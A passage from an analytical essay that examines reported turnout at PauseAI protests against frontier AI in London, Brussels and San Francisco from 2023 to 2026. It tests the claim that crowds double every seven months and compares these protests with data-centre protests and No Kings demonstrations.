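None of these counts comes from the police. All six crowds of 150 or more gathered on Saturdays, while the largest weekday protests drew roughly 100 people. The London protests with crowd counts in 2024 and 2025 were on two Mondays and a Sunday, so part of the jump to 300 in February 2026 may be because that protest was on a Saturday.

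Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised the last march in the table as part of a slightly different campaign. It followed the route PauseAI had used two weeks earlier. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited supporters to join climate, anti-racist, trade union and student blocs, and asked for regulation and democratic oversight without mentioning a pause.

### Counting a moving crowd

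PauseAI claimed that more than 300 people joined the London march of 28 February 2026, and Pull the Plug claimed 500. Real Media's reporter saw "a couple of hundred", and a volunteer who marched with Extinction Rebellion UK wrote of "thousands".

The two organisers' figures may measure different things. Miller said PauseAI UK's numbers tend to reflect the largest crowd present at any one time. Pull the Plug's 500 may instead include everyone who took part at some point in the day, even people who came only for the assembly afterwards.

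If so, both figures could be right. Suppose the crowd stayed at 300 for three hours, with new people arriving as others left. That makes 900 person-hours, so 500 different people would have taken part if the average marcher stayed for an hour and 48 minutes. "Thousands" is very hard to believe, because for even 2,000 people to have taken part, the average marcher would have had to leave after 27 minutes.

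Peak turnout was uncertain. Miller said the march had become too big for anyone to see all of it at once, and that moving people are hard to count. An observer can count 20 people in Parliament Square one by one, so the early figures are probably more accurate than the later ones, even though they come from fewer observers.

Sign-up lists are exact, but they record intentions. For the DeepMind protest in June 2025, 100 people signed up and about 60 came.

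The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, has a crowd size for only about 30 per cent of the American protests it records. According to its *US Protest Events*, larger and more widely covered gatherings are far more likely to have a recorded size. If the same is true of frontier AI protests, the typical protest was smaller than the table suggests.

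ACLED (2026), a research organisation that records protests and political violence around the world, sorts crowds into five bands: fewer than 20, 20 to 99, 100 to 999, 1,000 to 9,999, and 10,000 or more. If nobody reported a protest's size, ACLED assumes it drew 20 to 99 people, reasoning that reporters usually mention a large crowd and that very small protests are rare. They haven't been rare in this movement, where four of the nine counts in the table from before June 2025 are below 20.

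Using ACLED's size bands would remove most of the disagreement about the London march, since 200, 300 and 500 all fall between 100 and 999. But the choice among these figures matters a great deal for measuring growth, because going from 200 to 500 takes 1.3 doublings, or about nine months of growth at the rate PauseAI UK has claimed.

### The seven-month doubling

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller wrote that attendance at the chapter's protests had doubled approximately every seven months. As a formula, the claim is

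N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/7)

where N0 is the size of the first crowd and N(t) is the size t months later. After seven months the crowd has doubled, and after 14 it has quadrupled. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, the formula gives 300 × 2^(9/7), or about 730, by November.

The actual crowd in London that month was about 1,000, over a third larger. PauseAI UK had planned a protest at least twice the size of the February march, and it achieved that even by Pull the Plug's count of 500 for February. So growth since February was, if anything, faster than Miller's rate.

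The doubling time for turnout is the number of months between two protests divided by log2(N/N0), the number of doublings between them, where N0 is turnout at the earlier protest and N is turnout at the later one. The result depends heavily on which two protests one compares, and a single later count can't establish a growth rate.

| From | To | Months | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 in Brussels, May 2023 | 300 in London, February 2026 | 33 | 5.6 months |
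| 2 in London, May 2023 | 300 in London, February 2026 | 33 | 4.6 months |
| 20 in London, May 2024 | 60 in London, June 2025 | 13.6 | 8.6 months |
| 60 in London, June 2025 | 300 in London, February 2026 | 8 | 3.4 months |
| 300 in London, February 2026 | 1,000 in London, November 2026 | 8.7 | 5.0 months |
| 500 in London, February 2026 | 1,000 in London, November 2026 | 8.7 | 8.7 months |
| 5 in Brussels, May 2023 | 100 in Brussels, February 2026 | 33 | 7.6 months |
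| 25 in San Francisco, September 2023 | 200 in San Francisco, March 2026 | 29.7 | 9.9 months |

The first comparison is poor because it compares protests in two different cities and ends with a march that PauseAI organised with another group. Using only London protests fixes the first problem but not the second, and the first London crowd was only two people. One more person would have changed the doubling time from 4.6 months to 5.0, a difference that would not show a trend in public opinion. The two Brussels protests give the doubling time closest to seven months, though many of the 100 people there in 2026 had probably come for PauseAI's conference.

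A commenter on the review questioned the trend on similar grounds, noting that there were few data points, that the London crowd of February 2025 was no bigger than the one nine months earlier, and that the 300 people in February 2026 had not all come for PauseAI. Miller accepted that the objections were "basically valid" and said he hadn't meant people to take seven months seriously as a specific number. He thought the data still showed that the protests were growing at an increasing rate.

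In PauseAI's press release on the day of the February 2026 march, Miller said, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last." The weak turnout in February 2025, which he attributed to having little time to organise, contradicts this.

PauseAI's share of the joint march is harder to estimate. PauseAI UK said the two groups were equally represented, which would make its share 150 people. Miller thought this was a bit low because many people had come for both groups. He also said PauseAI had received more sign-ups than Pull the Plug, though one marcher had guessed the opposite. According to Miller, sign-ups for PauseAI alone showed a similar trend.

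150 fits Miller's rate better than 300. Running the formula backwards from 150 gives 68 people for June 2025 and 18 for May 2024, close to the 60 and 20 that observers reported. Starting from 300 gives figures about twice as high as those reported. But using 150 also removes most of the acceleration, which Miller considered the main point. It also makes November 2026 look like a break from the trend, because the formula then predicts about 365 people instead of 1,000.

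### A curve or a sudden jump

Miller thinks the protests should grow as AI improves, because more people will see enough evidence to worry about superhuman AI. He pictures the amount of evidence people need as a bell curve across the population, and he sees PauseAI UK's job as giving people something to do once they are worried.

The theory is plausible, but it doesn't predict a constant doubling time. The number of people past their threshold would rise slowly at first, then quickly as AI reached the levels where thresholds are most common, and slowly again once most people were worried. The pace would also depend on how quickly convincing evidence appeared, and it can appear all at once.

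Support seems to have jumped in September 2026. Miller told Foot that it had grown "pretty steadily" for three years and then "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". He credited Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and was telling the public that AI researchers seriously thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. News stories about AI agents hacking companies had also been prominent. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days.

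The November march is therefore a weak test of the seven-month rate, because a burst of news came between the two counts. It is better evidence of how many new supporters will turn out. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 new supporters, no more than 5 per cent of them marched in London two months later. Most of the crowd of 1,000 must still have come from outside PauseAI UK's regular volunteers, since the group had estimated earlier in the year that it had perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come when asked, and about 20 who put in more than three hours a month behind the scenes.

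Turnout in San Francisco did not jump in the same way, despite the same news. The protests there form a separate series, with different organisers. Nearly 200 people marched in March 2026. If turnout had doubled every seven months, about 430 people would have come to the protest at OpenAI on 14 November, also a Saturday, but about 150 did. This may be because organisers in San Francisco called four protests between mid-September and mid-November, which divided their supporters. London's organisers had two months after the surge to prepare for one big march, though PauseAI UK also held a smaller protest at Downing Street on 15 September.

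PauseAI UK has described a future march of a million people in Westminster. If turnout doubled every seven months from 300, it would reach a million in late 2032. In Miller's scenario, the march instead follows a serious but survivable AI disaster that alarms millions of people. PauseAI UK calls the march at once, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause.

The same commenter calculated that steady doubling would produce crowds of only about 10,000 by February 2029, a hundredth of what Miller described. The commenter gave continued doubling a 50 per cent chance, a suitable disaster 10 per cent and a government response 10 per cent, for a combined chance of 0.5 per cent. Miller objected that the figure for a government response was too low, because a government would be much more likely to respond after a disaster than before one. He put the chance of the disaster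 at about 30 per cent. Neither had much to base these numbers on, but they agreed that protests on the scale Miller described would need some shock from outside the movement.

### Bigger crowds, more places, more often

A movement can grow by drawing bigger crowds, protesting in more places or protesting more often. These three measures have changed in quite different ways.

The protests first spread to more places. Organisers announced seven locations for October 2023, about 14 cities took part in May 2024, and PauseAI listed 18 for February 2025. London's crowd stayed at about 20 between May 2024 and February 2025. PauseAI then concentrated on single cities and drew larger crowds, with 60 people at DeepMind and about 300 at King's Cross. The October 2026 walkout was again spread across many places, a claimed 50 cities and campuses, but only about two dozen people took part in San Francisco.

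Protests in 14 cities in May 2024 may have drawn as many as 280 people in total, nearly as many as marched through King's Cross in 2026. The largest single crowd is therefore a poor measure of how many people took part, especially when organisers choose between one march and many small ones.

Protests were hardly more frequent in late 2026 than in mid-2023. PauseAI's list has 12 protests in the 19 weeks from 19 May to 29 September 2023. There were protests on at least eight dates in the nearly 12 weeks from 15 September to 5 December 2026, which is almost the same rate. Some periods in between were quieter, with only four known protest dates from October 2023 to May 2024. These are minimum figures because small protests easily go unrecorded.

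### Data centres and No Kings

Opponents of data centres have protested in far more places. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) for May counted close to 75 American demonstrations against data centre construction so far that year. Over 40 per cent of them, at least 30, took place in April. That was about as many as there were against President Trump that month, but only around 4 per cent of all the demonstrations ACLED recorded in the country.

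On 18 July, data center opponents held 142 protests in 42 US states, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). HumansFirst coordinated them, apparently the same group that joined Michaël Trazzi's coalition for the San Francisco march in March. One of its founders was a leader in the Tea Party, the right-wing movement against taxes and government spending that began in 2009.

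People in many towns have a data centre nearby to object to, whether built or planned. ACLED cites a Pew Research Center finding that 42 per cent of Americans live within five miles of one. Residents can also complain to a local council with the power to refuse permission. The companies building frontier AI, by contrast, have offices in only a few cities, and a council in Missouri has no power over how they train their models.

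Individual data centre protests do not necessarily draw larger crowds. Xinhua's *Europe faces growing backlash against data centers amid resource concerns* (2026) reported hundreds of people at Ireland's first national protest against data centres, in Dublin on 7 November, a turnout similar to that of the London march in February. The protesters in Amsterdam the day before took much greater risks. They entered a Microsoft construction site, and police arrested more than 200 of them, which is more people than rallied outside OpenAI in San Francisco the following week.

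The largest American protests draw far more people than protests against AI. On 28 March 2026, a week after nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco, the third No Kings day against President Trump brought out at least 8 million people by the organisers' estimate. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) for April recorded more than 2,400 demonstrations that day, so the average crowd would have been about 3,300. Even if the organisers' estimate was three times the true number, the average No Kings demonstration would still have been slightly larger than PauseAI's record crowd in London.

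No Kings is an unusually high bar for comparison, because ACLED has recorded no day with more demonstrations since it began covering the United States in 2020. Even the war with Iran prompted far fewer American demonstrations. ACLED counted just over 90 against it in the first week of March, and soon there were fewer than a dozen a week.
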